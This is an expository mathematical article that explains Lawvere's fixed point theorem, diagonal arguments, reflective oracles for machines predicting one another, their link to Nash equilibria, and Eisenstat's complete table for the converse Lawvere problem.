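# Reflective oracles and Lawvere's fixed point theorem

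## Why machines cannot list or predict themselves: the diagonal argument

F. William Lawvere published his fixed point theorem in 1969. It is a result in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. A fixed point is a value that a map sends to itself. For example, squaring fixes 0 and 1, while adding one fixes no number. Lawvere proved that if a table lists every function of a given kind, then every map on the table's values has a fixed point. The map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no table of 0s and 1s can list every function of its kind. Lawvere (2006), in a reprint of *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, recalled that he had wanted to demystify Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth by deriving both from very simple algebra.

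A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that lets machines reason about one another despite this obstacle. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines it as a source of answers about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same source, and allows it to answer some questions at random. The randomness avoids a problem that arises when every answer must be definite.

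### A table with a missing row

The example table has three rows and three columns, both numbered 0, 1 and 2, and every cell contains a 0 or a 1. The bold entries lie on the diagonal, where the row and column numbers match.

| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| diagonal, flipped | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each entry gives 1, 0, 1, which is not a row of the table because it differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2.

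There are eight possible rows of length three, so counting alone shows that three rows leave some out. The recipe is useful because it works for a table of any size, including an infinite one. If we add 1, 0, 1 to the table as row 3, we also need a column 3 to keep the table square. This puts a new entry on the diagonal, and flipping the longer diagonal gives another missing row. A diagonal argument is a proof that a table omits some function, made by changing the entry where each row meets its own index.

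The diagonal is only the most convenient choice of entries to flip. Yanofsky points out in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that one can instead flip any one entry from each column, as long as every row contains at least one flipped entry. He then asks whether self-reference really plays a role in these arguments, and leaves the question open.

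### Lawvere's theorem

Let E(a, x) be the entry in row a and column x of the table. The labels a and x come from the same set A, and the entries come from a set B. Row a is then the function from A to B that sends x to E(a, x). The table is complete if every function h from A to B appears as a row, meaning that for each h there is a label a with E(a, x) = h(x) for all x.

**Theorem.** If E is complete, every map g from B to B has a fixed point.

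**Proof.** For any g, let h(x) = g(E(x, x)), so that h applies g to each diagonal entry. This h is a function from A to B, so by completeness it is some row a, and E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so g fixes the entry E(a, a).

The proof is simple, so the main task in any application is to check whether the hypothesis holds. Higuchi (2026) proves in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that if "every function" means all functions from A to B, without restriction, a complete table exists only when A is non-empty and B has exactly one element. If B has at least two elements, b₀ and b₁, there is no complete table because the map that sends b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀ has no fixed point.

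For this reason Lawvere worked in a general category rather than only with sets. The choice of category settles which functions are permitted, such as the computable or the continuous ones, and the table needs only those as rows. The map g must also be permitted. Let B^A be the space of permitted functions from A to B. A table is then a map f from A to B^A, which sends each index to its row. The map f is point-surjective if it reaches every function in B^A, so that the table has every permitted function as a row. The term includes "point" because the objects of a general category need not have elements, and Lawvere uses maps out of a one-point object in their place. In any cartesian closed category, meaning one with products and function spaces, if some A has a point-surjective map to B^A, then every map from B to B has a fixed point.

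If a table only approximates every possible row, a map on its values may still have no fixed point. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in nLab, an online encyclopaedia of category theory, gives an example using infinite sequences of points on a circle. There is a countable list of these sequences that approximates every other one as closely as one likes in any finite number of places. A table with these sequences as its rows is therefore complete up to approximation, yet turning the circle through a right angle moves every point.

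### A conditional with two uses

By the theorem, if a table is complete, then every map on its values has a fixed point. Mathematicians also use the contrapositive, that if some map on the values has no fixed point, then no complete table exists. Lawvere remarks that this contrapositive is the famous diagonal argument. Yanofsky concludes that "there are really no paradoxes", only limitations, because an apparent paradox is a proof that some table or language cannot be as complete as people had assumed.

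The positive direction has almost no examples among plain sets, but Higuchi works one out in which the indices and the values are both sets of natural numbers. Each set serves as a list of instructions of the form "once the input contains these finitely many numbers, output that number", with every instruction coded as a number. Under his coding, 14 stands for "always output 4" and 98 for "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2", so row {14, 98} turns the empty set into {4} and the set {1, 2} into {4, 7}. The permitted functions are those in which each output depends on a finite part of the input and a larger input never removes an output. This restriction allows the table to have a row for every permitted function, so every permitted function has a fixed point. For example, the function that adds one to each member of a set and then includes 0 fixes the set of all natural numbers.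 Taking the complement of a set has no fixed point, but it is not a permitted function because it removes outputs as the input grows.

The oldest result in the negative direction is Cantor's theorem that, for any set A, no list indexed by A contains every subset of A. Each subset corresponds to a function from A to {0, 1} that sends members to 1 and everything else to 0, and swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point. The missing subset consists of every x that does not belong to the subset listed at x. Cantor's own proof, which Yanofsky reprints in translation, uses nearly the same notation. Cantor takes the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose only values are 0 and 1, supposes that a single φ(x, z) yields all of them as z varies, and builds a function g(x) that differs from φ(x, x) at every x. He concludes that for every infinite size there is a larger one.

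For machines, the relevant functions are the total computable ones, those for which some program halts with an answer on every input. There are as many programs as natural numbers, so a list of all total computable functions with values 0 and 1 exists as a mathematical object, but the diagonal argument shows that no table of them is computable. Suppose F(m, n) is total and computable, and its rows are exactly these functions. Then h(n) = 1 − F(n, n) is also total and computable with values 0 and 1, so it is some row k. Setting n = k gives F(k, k) = 1 − F(k, k), which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

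### How a universal machine escapes

Yet the paper that introduced Turing machines (Turing, 1936) also described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine and does what that machine would do. Its modern counterpart is a table U, where U(e, x) is the output of program e on input x. The rows of U include every computable function.

The flip does not lead to a contradiction in this table because U is partial, meaning that some entries have no value because the program never halts. The program that computes 1 − U(n, n) on input n has an index k. On input k it must first find U(k, k), which is its own output on input k, and for that it must first find U(k, k) again. It therefore runs forever, and both sides of the equation U(k, k) = 1 − U(k, k) are undefined. If we treat "no answer" as a third value, the flip leaves that value unchanged.

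Turing proved that no machine can sort the descriptions of machines that print digits forever from the descriptions of machines that get stuck. Suppose a sorting machine exists. Then we can use it to build a second machine that lists the machines that print forever and copies the diagonal, taking the first digit of the first machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. By construction, the second machine never gets stuck, so it is on its own list. But when it reaches itself, it has to work out the digit it is about to write by first working out that same digit, so it gets stuck, which is a contradiction. This proof copies the diagonal without flipping any digits. A quicker argument flips the diagonal of a list of the computable sequences and claims that the result is a computable sequence missing from the list. Turing pointed out that this argument wrongly assumes the flipped sequence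 is computable, when computing it would require the same impossible sorting.

Textbooks often credit Turing's 1936 paper with proving the undecidability of the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) cautions that neither the term nor the usual self-referential proof appears in Turing's paper, whose machines are meant to run forever. The usual proof supposes that some total computable function H(e, x) correctly determines whether program e halts on input x. One could then write a program that halts on input n exactly when H(n, n) gives the answer that program n does not halt on n. Run on its own index, this program would halt if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

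Partial functions also allow a positive result. Stephen Kleene proved that for any total computable function f from programs to programs, some program e computes the same partial function as f(e). The two programs behave identically, but their code may differ. For example, if f adds one to a program's number, it changes every program, but the theorem still guarantees two consecutive programs that compute the same partial function. The same technique produces programs that can refer to their own source code, and pairs of programs that can refer to each other's.

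### Two players who predict each other

A table of programs can include one that never halts, but a player in a game has to make a move. Fallenstein and colleagues open their paper with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic Turing machines with unlimited computing power, each has the other's source code, and each predicts the other perfectly. If the first player chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first predicts that too and chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads. Starting from tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

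Written as equations, the puzzle repeats the diagonal argument. Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let a be the first player's move and b the second's. The first player wants a = b and the second wants b = 1 − a. Both can get what they want only if a = 1 − a, which is impossible because the map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point.

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. If both players do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, and neither ever moves. The economist Ken Binmore described this difficulty in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). In the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, he imagines machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before play. He grants that a universal machine can predict the others perfectly from these descriptions, but says it cannot do that and "simultaneously participate in the action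 of the game". He considered perfect rationality an unattainable ideal in this sense.

Giving machines a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any given ordinary program halts, does not let them predict all machines of their own type. A machine with the oracle can predict every ordinary machine, but its opponent in Matching Pennies has the oracle too, and the oracle does not cover machines that use it. A second, stronger oracle would cover those machines but not its own users. The old argument applies at every level. If some machine of a given type could predict all machines of that type, another could use it to predict itself and then do the opposite.

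Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, meet the same obstacle with an idealised predictor that considers every program as a possible explanation of its data. They consider a more modest oracle that reports the output of any machine, including machines that call the oracle, and may return either bit when the machine runs forever. This exception doesn't help with a machine that queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite. That machine halts, so the oracle must report its output correctly, but it can't, because the machine returns the opposite of whichever bit the oracle gives.

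### From bits to probabilities

Game theorists have long resolved Matching Pennies by letting the players randomise. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and in it both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Classical game theory doesn't explain how a machine inside the world could come to play this way, because it specifies the players separately instead of treating them as programs that are part of the world. Allowing probabilities does, however, remove the algebraic obstacle. The map that swaps 0 and 1 has no fixed point, but its extension to the whole interval [0, 1], which sends x to 1 − x, fixes 1/2.

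Like this map, every continuous map g from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, by Brouwer's theorem in one dimension. The difference g(x) − x is zero or positive at x = 0, because g(0) cannot be below 0, and zero or negative at x = 1, because g(1) cannot be above 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in [0, 1], and at that point g(x) = x. The proof does not show where the fixed point is or how many there are.

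Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous map. The map that sends everything below 1/2 to 1 and everything else to 0 has no fixed point, because it jumps at 1/2. Similar jumps arise when players respond to probabilities. In Matching Pennies, the second player should choose heads if the first is more likely to choose tails, and tails if heads is more likely. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano therefore use Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's by allowing a map to take a set of values at a jump.

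Lawvere's theorem shows that a complete table implies fixed points, but it doesn't show the converse. Brouwer's theorem proves that fixed points exist without providing a table. Together, these theorems left open whether some space X has a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1], a question the mathematician Scott Garrabrant posed in 2017.

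## How a reflective oracle answers the liar machine

Matching Pennies has an equilibrium when players can randomise, and Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano let an oracle randomise too. Their oracle O answers questions about probabilistic oracle machines, which are Turing machines that can flip coins and query an oracle whose answers may be random. Each question is whether a given machine, which may itself use O, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. O answers 1 for "greater" or 0 for "less".

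### The two conditions

A query is a pair (M, p), where p is a rational number from 0 to 1 and M is a machine that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. Let P(M = 1) be the probability that M outputs 1 when it runs with O. For Fallenstein and colleagues, O is reflective if two conditions hold for every query:

- If P(M = 1) > p, then O(M, p) = 1 with probability 1.
- If P(M = 1) < p, then O(M, p) = 0 with probability 1.

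When P(M = 1) is exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer 1 with any probability from 0 to 1.

Separate calls to O are independent, even when they repeat the same query, so the probability of answering 1 to each query describes the oracle completely. Games need this independence. If O always repeated its first answer to a query, and the first player in Matching Pennies chose a side by querying O, the second player could send the same query, learn the first player's move and win every time by playing the opposite.

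The definition also has a stronger form for machines that may run forever, where P(M = 1) and P(M = 0) can add up to less than 1. The condition for answering 1 stays the same, but O has to answer 0 only when P(M = 0) > 1 − p. For a machine that is sure to halt, this is the same as P(M = 1) < p. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this form as its definition. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. O must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5. Between those values either answer is allowed, because the missing 0.2 could count towards either output.

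*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restricts this freedom to a single point. Each machine has a cutoff q, somewhere from P(M = 1) to 1 − P(M = 0), and O answers 1 when p is below q, answers 0 when p is above q, and may randomise only when p = q. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses the same version. With a cutoff, a machine can estimate q by binary search, first querying p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. If one of these values is exactly q, the random answer may send the search in either direction, but the search still converges to q.

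### Three machines by hand

The liar machine M queries O about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer, so M = 1 − O(M, 0.5). It can do this because, by Kleene's theorem, a program can refer to its own code. If O answers 1 to this query with probability x, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

If x is below 0.5, then M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, so O must answer 1 with certainty. That makes x equal to 1, a contradiction. If x is above 0.5, the same reasoning makes x equal to 0, also a contradiction. So x must be 0.5. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, neither condition applies, and O may answer by flipping a fair coin. As Leike and colleagues note, every reflective oracle must give this machine the answer 1 with probability 0.5.

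The oracle's coin is fair only when the query's threshold is 1/2. For M = 1 − O(M, 0.3), the machine still outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, but the tie is now at 1 − x = 0.3. Any x below 0.7 would force x = 1, and any x above 0.7 would force x = 0, so x must be 0.7 and M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. In general, a liar with threshold p forces x = 1 − p, so no single rule for ties, such as always tossing a fair coin, works for every machine.

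The truth-teller, M = O(M, 0.5), repeats the oracle's answer, so both output 1 with the same probability x. The values x = 1 and x = 0 are solutions because the machine then always outputs the answer that O gives. The value x = 0.5 is also a solution because it ties with the threshold, and any answer is permissible in a tie. Other values fail. For instance, x = 0.8 is above the threshold, so O would always have to answer 1, which would force x = 1. The truth-teller therefore has three solutions, while the liar has one, and the definition allows all three.

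### Why a single-valued threshold jumps over the solution

For the liar with threshold 0.5, let F(x) be the set of answer probabilities that the conditions permit when O answers 1 with probability x. F(x) is {1} when x < 0.5, {0} when x > 0.5, and the whole interval [0, 1] when x = 0.5. A reflective oracle needs a fixed point of this set-valued map, meaning an x that belongs to F(x). In the drawing, the thick line is the graph of F, the dots mark the diagonal where input and output are equal, and the star is where they meet.

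```
F(x)
1.00  ==========#         .
0.75            #    .
0.50            *
0.25       .    #
0.00  .         #==========
      0        0.5        1   x
```

Suppose O had to answer 1 whenever P(M = 1) is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The vertical stretch would shrink to a single endpoint, and the graph would drop from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. The graph meets the diagonal only when the whole vertical stretch is filled in.

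### Why a reflective oracle exists

A full oracle has to satisfy the conditions for every machine at once, including machines that query O about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. Shizuo Kakutani proved the theorem for finite-dimensional spaces in 1941, and Ky Fan extended it to infinite dimensions in 1952.

**Theorem (Kakutani and Fan).** Let A be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex topological vector space. Suppose f assigns to each point of A a non-empty, closed, convex subset of A, and f has a closed graph. Then some point a of A belongs to f(a).

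Here the space consists of infinite lists of real numbers, and a sequence of lists converges to a given list if each entry converges to the corresponding entry of that list. This space meets the technical condition of being locally convex. The function f has a closed graph if b is in f(a) whenever points aₙ converge to a and points bₙ in f(aₙ) converge to b.

The points of A are pairs of functions (query, eval), which Benya Fallenstein introduced in a 2015 forum post, *Multibit reflective oracles*. The number query(M, p) is a guess at the probability that O answers 1 to (M, p), and eval(M) is a guess at the probability that M outputs 1. All the guesses lie between 0 and 1, and they may be inconsistent with each other at first. The map f sends each pair to the set of corrected pairs (query′, eval′). In a corrected pair, query′(M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p, 0 if eval(M) < p, and any value from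 0 to 1 if eval(M) = p.

To correct eval, treat the contents of a machine's tapes as part of its description, so that the state of M after one step is another machine. There are then four cases, depending on what M does first:

- If M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
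- If M queries O about (K, p) and becomes N on answer 0 and N′ on answer 1, then eval′(M) = (1 − y)·eval(N) + y·eval(N′), where y = query(K, p).
- If M halts, eval′(M) is 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 0. For any other output it may take any value.

If the answer is 0, the liar machine M becomes a machine that outputs 1, and if the answer is 1, it becomes one that outputs 0. At a fixed point, these machines have eval values 1 and 0, so eval(M) = (1 − x)·1 + x·0 = 1 − x. The rule for query then allows only x = 0.5, as before.

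Working one step at a time avoids a difficulty with machines that may not halt. Consider a machine that repeats some query until O answers 1, then outputs 1. If x is the chance of answer 1 on each call, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 for every positive x but with probability 0 when x = 0, so the true output probability jumps at 0. At a fixed point, the one-step rule requires eval(M) = x + (1 − x)·eval(M), which gives eval(M) = 1 when x is positive and permits any value when x = 0. The jump therefore becomes a vertical stretch like the one in the drawing.

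Each hypothesis of the theorem has a job:

- **Compactness** keeps approximate solutions from drifting away without a limit. On the whole real line, adding one is continuous and moves every point. Every entry here lies in [0, 1], and Tychonoff's theorem says that a product of compact spaces is compact.
- **Convexity of A** means that the average of two pairs is again a pair. A circle is compact but not convex, and a quarter turn moves all of its points.
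- **Non-empty values** guarantee that every pair has a correction. They hold because the rules set each entry separately, so they never conflict.
- **Convex values** hold because each rule permits either one number or the whole of [0, 1]. If O could answer a tie only with a definite 0 or a definite 1, the liar would have no solution.
- **The closed graph** depends on the strict inequalities in the definition. If eval(M) > p in the limit, then eval(M) > p from some point in the sequence onwards, so query′(M, p) is 1 from there on and its limit is 1. The rules for eval involve only sums and products of a few entries, which pass to the limit directly.

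In a comment on Fallenstein's post, Cole Wyeth observed that using sequences to test for a closed graph is valid only in certain spaces, such as those whose topology comes from a distance. The space used here qualifies because there are only countably many machines and rational thresholds, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* contains the full check.

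The theorem therefore gives a pair that is one of its own corrections. Let O answer according to the pair's query function. By induction on the number of steps, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. As T grows, this gives P(M = 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M = 0). So eval(M) is a cutoff as described above, and O is reflective, even for machines that may not halt.

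The proof gives no method for finding O. Leike and colleagues note that it is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice, and they give a different construction that approaches an oracle through computable guesses. O is also not unique. The truth-teller shows this, and so do machines that loop forever in a single state, because the one-step rule requires only that eval(M) = eval(M) for them. One oracle may treat such a machine as a fair coin and another as a machine that always outputs 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this arbitrary treatment of non-halting machines as a drawback of the approach.

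### An agent that asks one question

A reflective oracle lets an agent choose well without simulating its surroundings. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a program W(a) that models what would happen if the agent took action a. The agent follows causal decision theory, which rates an action by the consequences it would cause. Its utility function u assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1.

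If W contains other agents, running it to estimate expected utilities could start the same endless loop of simulations as in Matching Pennies. Instead, define a machine E that runs W(1) and W(0) and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2.

The average of this over the randomness in W is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent sends the query (E, 1/2) and takes whichever action O returns. If action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. O must answer 0, so the agent takes the $20. By their Theorem 3.1, O is reflective on this query if and only if the agent's choice always maximises expected utility. At a tie, a random answer does not lower the agent's expected utility. An agent with more actions can compare them two at a time and keep the better one.

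The agent calls O once and halts without ever running E, so another agent's world program can safely include it.

### From agents to equilibria and back

When n such agents share a world, each agent i has its own comparison machine Eᵢ, in which the other agents' programs choose their own moves. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. By Theorem 4.1, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if O is reflective on the n queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). In an equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best against the others' strategies, and by Theorem 3.1 each agent here does the same.

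In Matching Pennies, let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, with utility 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first player wins with probability b by choosing heads and 1 − b by choosing tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2 = b. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − a. If a were above 0.5, O would make the second player choose tails, so b = 0. O would then make the first player choose tails too, so a = 0, contradicting the assumption. Values of a below 0.5 fail in the same way, so a = 0.5. Then b must also be 0.5, since any other value would make the first player's choice certain. Together the players form a liar machine in which the first copies the second and the second negates the first. Neither needs its own coin because the randomness comes from O's answers.

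Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs also arises from some reflective oracle. A stronger version of the existence theorem lets us fix O's answers to some queries in advance and still make O reflective on all the rest. Given any equilibrium, we fix the answer to each query (Eᵢ, 1/2) to be 1 with probability sᵢ. The stronger theorem then gives an O that is reflective on every other query, and by Theorem 4.1, it is also reflective on the fixed ones. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

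Theorem 5.1 goes in the opposite direction, from games to oracles. It starts with a finite set of n queries that is closed (its machines query O only about pairs in the set) and bounded (each machine makes at most B calls). From these queries, Fallenstein and colleagues build a game with n(2B + 1) players. Each query (M, p) has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 represents the probability that O answers 1. Choosing 0 gives this player a payoff of p, and choosing 1 gives an expected payoff of P(M = 1), so at equilibrium the player's strategy satisfies both reflection conditions.

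The remaining players supply independent answers. If each answer to a query is 1 with probability x, a machine that sends the query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1 will output 1 with probability x². A single player's move cannot reproduce this. Each main player therefore has B copies, and B auxiliary players force the copies to use the same probability as the main player by playing a variant of Matching Pennies against them. For the original liar, n and B are both 1, so the game has three players. If the copy chooses 1 with probability x, the main player earns an average of 1 − x from choosing 1 and 0.5 from choosing 0. The only equilibrium has x = 0.5.

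John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium. His theorem implies that a suitable oracle exists for these finite sets of queries, so no infinite-dimensional theorem is needed. Any algorithm that finds equilibria will also find the oracle's answers.

### Where the idea came from

Reflective oracles grew out of an attempt to give a logic its own notion of truth. In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász drafted a paper on a logic that assigns probabilities to its own sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that held the workshop that led to the draft, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Christiano proposed using a fixed point theorem to prove such a reflection principle consistent. Joseph Miller had already used the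 same kind of theorem in computability theory.

In 2014 Fallenstein combined this principle with the mixed strategies of game theory. The first version was a truth predicate for set theory that took two incompatible sentences, reported which one was true, and could answer at random if neither was. Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2015) traces the later steps in *Forum Digest*. Christiano suggested in a comment that Turing machines could replace the logic, and Fallenstein made the change in the next post. The oracle in that post answered 0 about any program that did not halt with every possible oracle. In January 2015 Fallenstein dropped that rule and let the oracle fill in the missing probabilities. MIRI announced the resulting papers that April in *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*.

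## Does Lawvere's hypothesis fail, or does it hold harmlessly?

A machine with a reflective oracle can query it about any machine that uses the same oracle, which the diagonal argument seemed to forbid. This does not contradict Lawvere's theorem. For machines whose outputs are certain, no complete table of the relevant functions exists, so the theorem does not apply. For probabilities, a complete table does exist, and every permitted map on the values has a fixed point, as the theorem implies.

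### Certain outputs

Some functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1} can be computed by a machine with oracle O that outputs the correct bit with probability 1 on every input. No machine of this kind can compute a table that has all of these functions as rows. Flipping the bits on the table's diagonal gives another such function that differs from every row, just as it does for ordinary computable tables. The oracle makes no difference because flipping a bit takes no queries.

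A table that contains all of these rows does exist, but some of its entries are random. Let G(m, n) be O's answer to the query of whether machine m outputs 1 on input n with probability above 1/2. If machine m's output on input n is certain, G(m, n) equals that output, so every function that a machine computes with certainty is a row of G. Let k be the index of the machine that returns the opposite of G(n, n) on input n. On input k this is the liar machine, so G(k, k) is a fair coin toss. By the argument above, any table that contains all of these rows must have some random entries.

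### Eisenstat's complete table

Eisenstat (2017) proved in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* that the table can be complete for probabilities. A function g from the natural numbers to [0, 1] is O-computable if some machine with oracle O halts with probability 1 on every input and, on input n, outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise.

**Theorem (Eisenstat).** For every reflective oracle O, there is an O-computable table f(i)(n) whose rows include every O-computable function from the natural numbers to [0, 1].

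The obvious candidate for row i is the list of probabilities with which machine i outputs 1. But some machines run forever, and running such a machine does not compute its row. Eisenstat's totalizing lemma solves this by giving a computable procedure that turns any machine i into a machine τ(i) that halts with probability 1, outputs 0 or 1, and outputs each bit with at least the probability that machine i does.

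The new machine never runs machine i. It keeps an interval, which starts as [0, 1], and in each round it does two things. It queries O about whether machine i outputs 1 with probability above the midpoint, and it tosses a fair coin. On heads it stops and outputs O's answer. On tails it keeps the upper half of the interval if the answer was 1 and the lower half if it was 0, then begins another round. If machine i outputs 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the first four rounds go like this:

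| round | interval | midpoint | O's answer | chance of stopping in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 0.6875 | 1 | 1/16 |

By the end of round 4, the new machine has output 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.6875 and output 0 with probability 1/4. O's answers are the binary digits of 0.7, and the machine outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The total probability of output 1 is therefore exactly 0.7.

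Ties do not change the number that the answers encode. If the probability is 0.625, the third query is a tie. If the answer is 1, every later answer is 0 and the binary expansion is 0.101000…, and if the answer is 0, every later answer is 1 and the expansion is 0.100111…. Both expansions equal 0.625.

If machine i sometimes runs forever, the search ends somewhere in the range where O can give either answer. The earlier example, which outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, becomes a machine that always halts and outputs 1 with some probability from 0.3 to 0.5.

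This repair is not possible for ordinary programs. Consider the program d that, on input n, runs program n on n and flips the answer if it is 0 or 1. Suppose a total computable function h with values 0 and 1 agreed with d wherever d halts with a bit. Some program k computes h. Since k halts on input k with output h(k), d outputs 1 − h(k) on the same input. But h agrees with d there, so h(k) = 1 − h(k), which is impossible. Hence no such h exists.

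The theorem now follows. Let row i of the table hold the probabilities with which τ(i) outputs 1. If machine i computes g, then τ(i) outputs 1 with probability at least g(n) and 0 with probability at least 1 − g(n). These lower bounds add up to 1, so both are exact and row i is g.

### The diagonal of the complete table

The function n ↦ 1 − f(n)(n) is O-computable, because a machine can run τ(n) on input n and flip the result. It therefore equals row k of f for some k, which gives f(k)(k) = 1 − f(k)(k). This equation has no solution in bits, but here it has the solution f(k)(k) = 1/2.

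Machine k runs another machine and always returns the opposite bit, so the two bits differ in every run. This is consistent with the table, which records only probabilities. If a machine outputs 1 half the time, a machine that reverses its output also outputs 1 half the time, so the two have the same entry.

Lawvere's hypothesis therefore holds for O-computable functions into [0, 1], but every permitted map has a fixed point. The threshold map, which jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, has no fixed point, so the old contradiction would return if a machine with oracle O could apply it to the diagonal entries. Therefore, no machine with a reflective oracle can always determine whether another machine's probability is at least 1/2. O answers correctly when the probability is above or below 1/2, but its answer may be random when the probability is exactly 1/2, where the map jumps.

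Eisenstat compares the table with Gödel's 1946 remark that, for computable functions, the diagonal procedure "does not lead outside the defined notion". Gödel called this a kind of miracle. This is possible with a universal machine because some entries have no value. In Eisenstat's table every entry has a value, which seems to him even closer to contradiction.

Lawvere stated his theorem for cartesian closed categories, and Eisenstat did not construct one from the O-computable functions. The calculation doesn't need one because, as Higuchi observes, the proof uses only the row for the altered diagonal and doesn't use a function space once the table is a function of two variables.

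### A circular proof of Brouwer's theorem

Eisenstat also uses the table to derive Brouwer's theorem in any finite dimension. Let h be a continuous map from the cube [0, 1]^m to itself. Eisenstat first encodes h in an ordinary deterministic oracle, which records, for each box with rational corners and each rational range of values, whether h sends the box into that range. With this oracle, a machine can take approximate information about a point p and output 1 with probability equal to any chosen coordinate of h(p).

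The machine narrows down the coordinate by keeping either the lower two thirds or the upper two thirds of the current range. These overlap in the middle third, so either choice is correct if the coordinate lies there. Halves would not work, because the machine might never be able to tell which half to keep if the coordinate were exactly at the midpoint.

The construction of a reflective oracle still works when every machine can also query this extra oracle. Eisenstat then combines m rows of the resulting table at a time, so that each entry is a point of the cube. Applying h to the diagonal gives a function that must be a row, say row i, and the ith entry of that row is a fixed point of h.

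Eisenstat calls this proof circular because it gets the reflective oracle from Kakutani's theorem, which generalises Brouwer's. The proof is therefore not independent evidence for Brouwer's theorem, but it is useful for locating the difficulty, which lies almost entirely in obtaining a complete table. Given the table, Lawvere's short calculation produces the fixed point.

### The topological question

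Garrabrant's question, the converse Lawvere problem, concerns continuous functions instead of computable ones. The question is whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map onto [0, 1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to [0, 1].

McCallum (2020) recounts in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* that the motive came from decision theory. Let X be the space of all possible agents, and suppose each agent observes one other agent and then takes action A with some probability. Each agent then has a policy, which is a continuous function from X to [0, 1]. If the map from agents to policies is continuous, a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. If the map is also onto, every policy belongs to some agent. If a space with such a map existed, the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem would also follow directly from Lawvere's.

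Eisenstat's table does not settle whether Lawvere's hypothesis fails or holds harmlessly, and he claims to answer the question only "in spirit". The table is indexed by the natural numbers, which form a discrete space. Every function on a discrete space is continuous, so there are uncountably many continuous functions to list but only countably many rows.

Cantor's argument does not rule out a suitable X, because every continuous map from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. It does rule out the corresponding space for a circle, since a rotation moves every point. So any proposed construction that would also work with a circle in place of the interval must contain a mistake.

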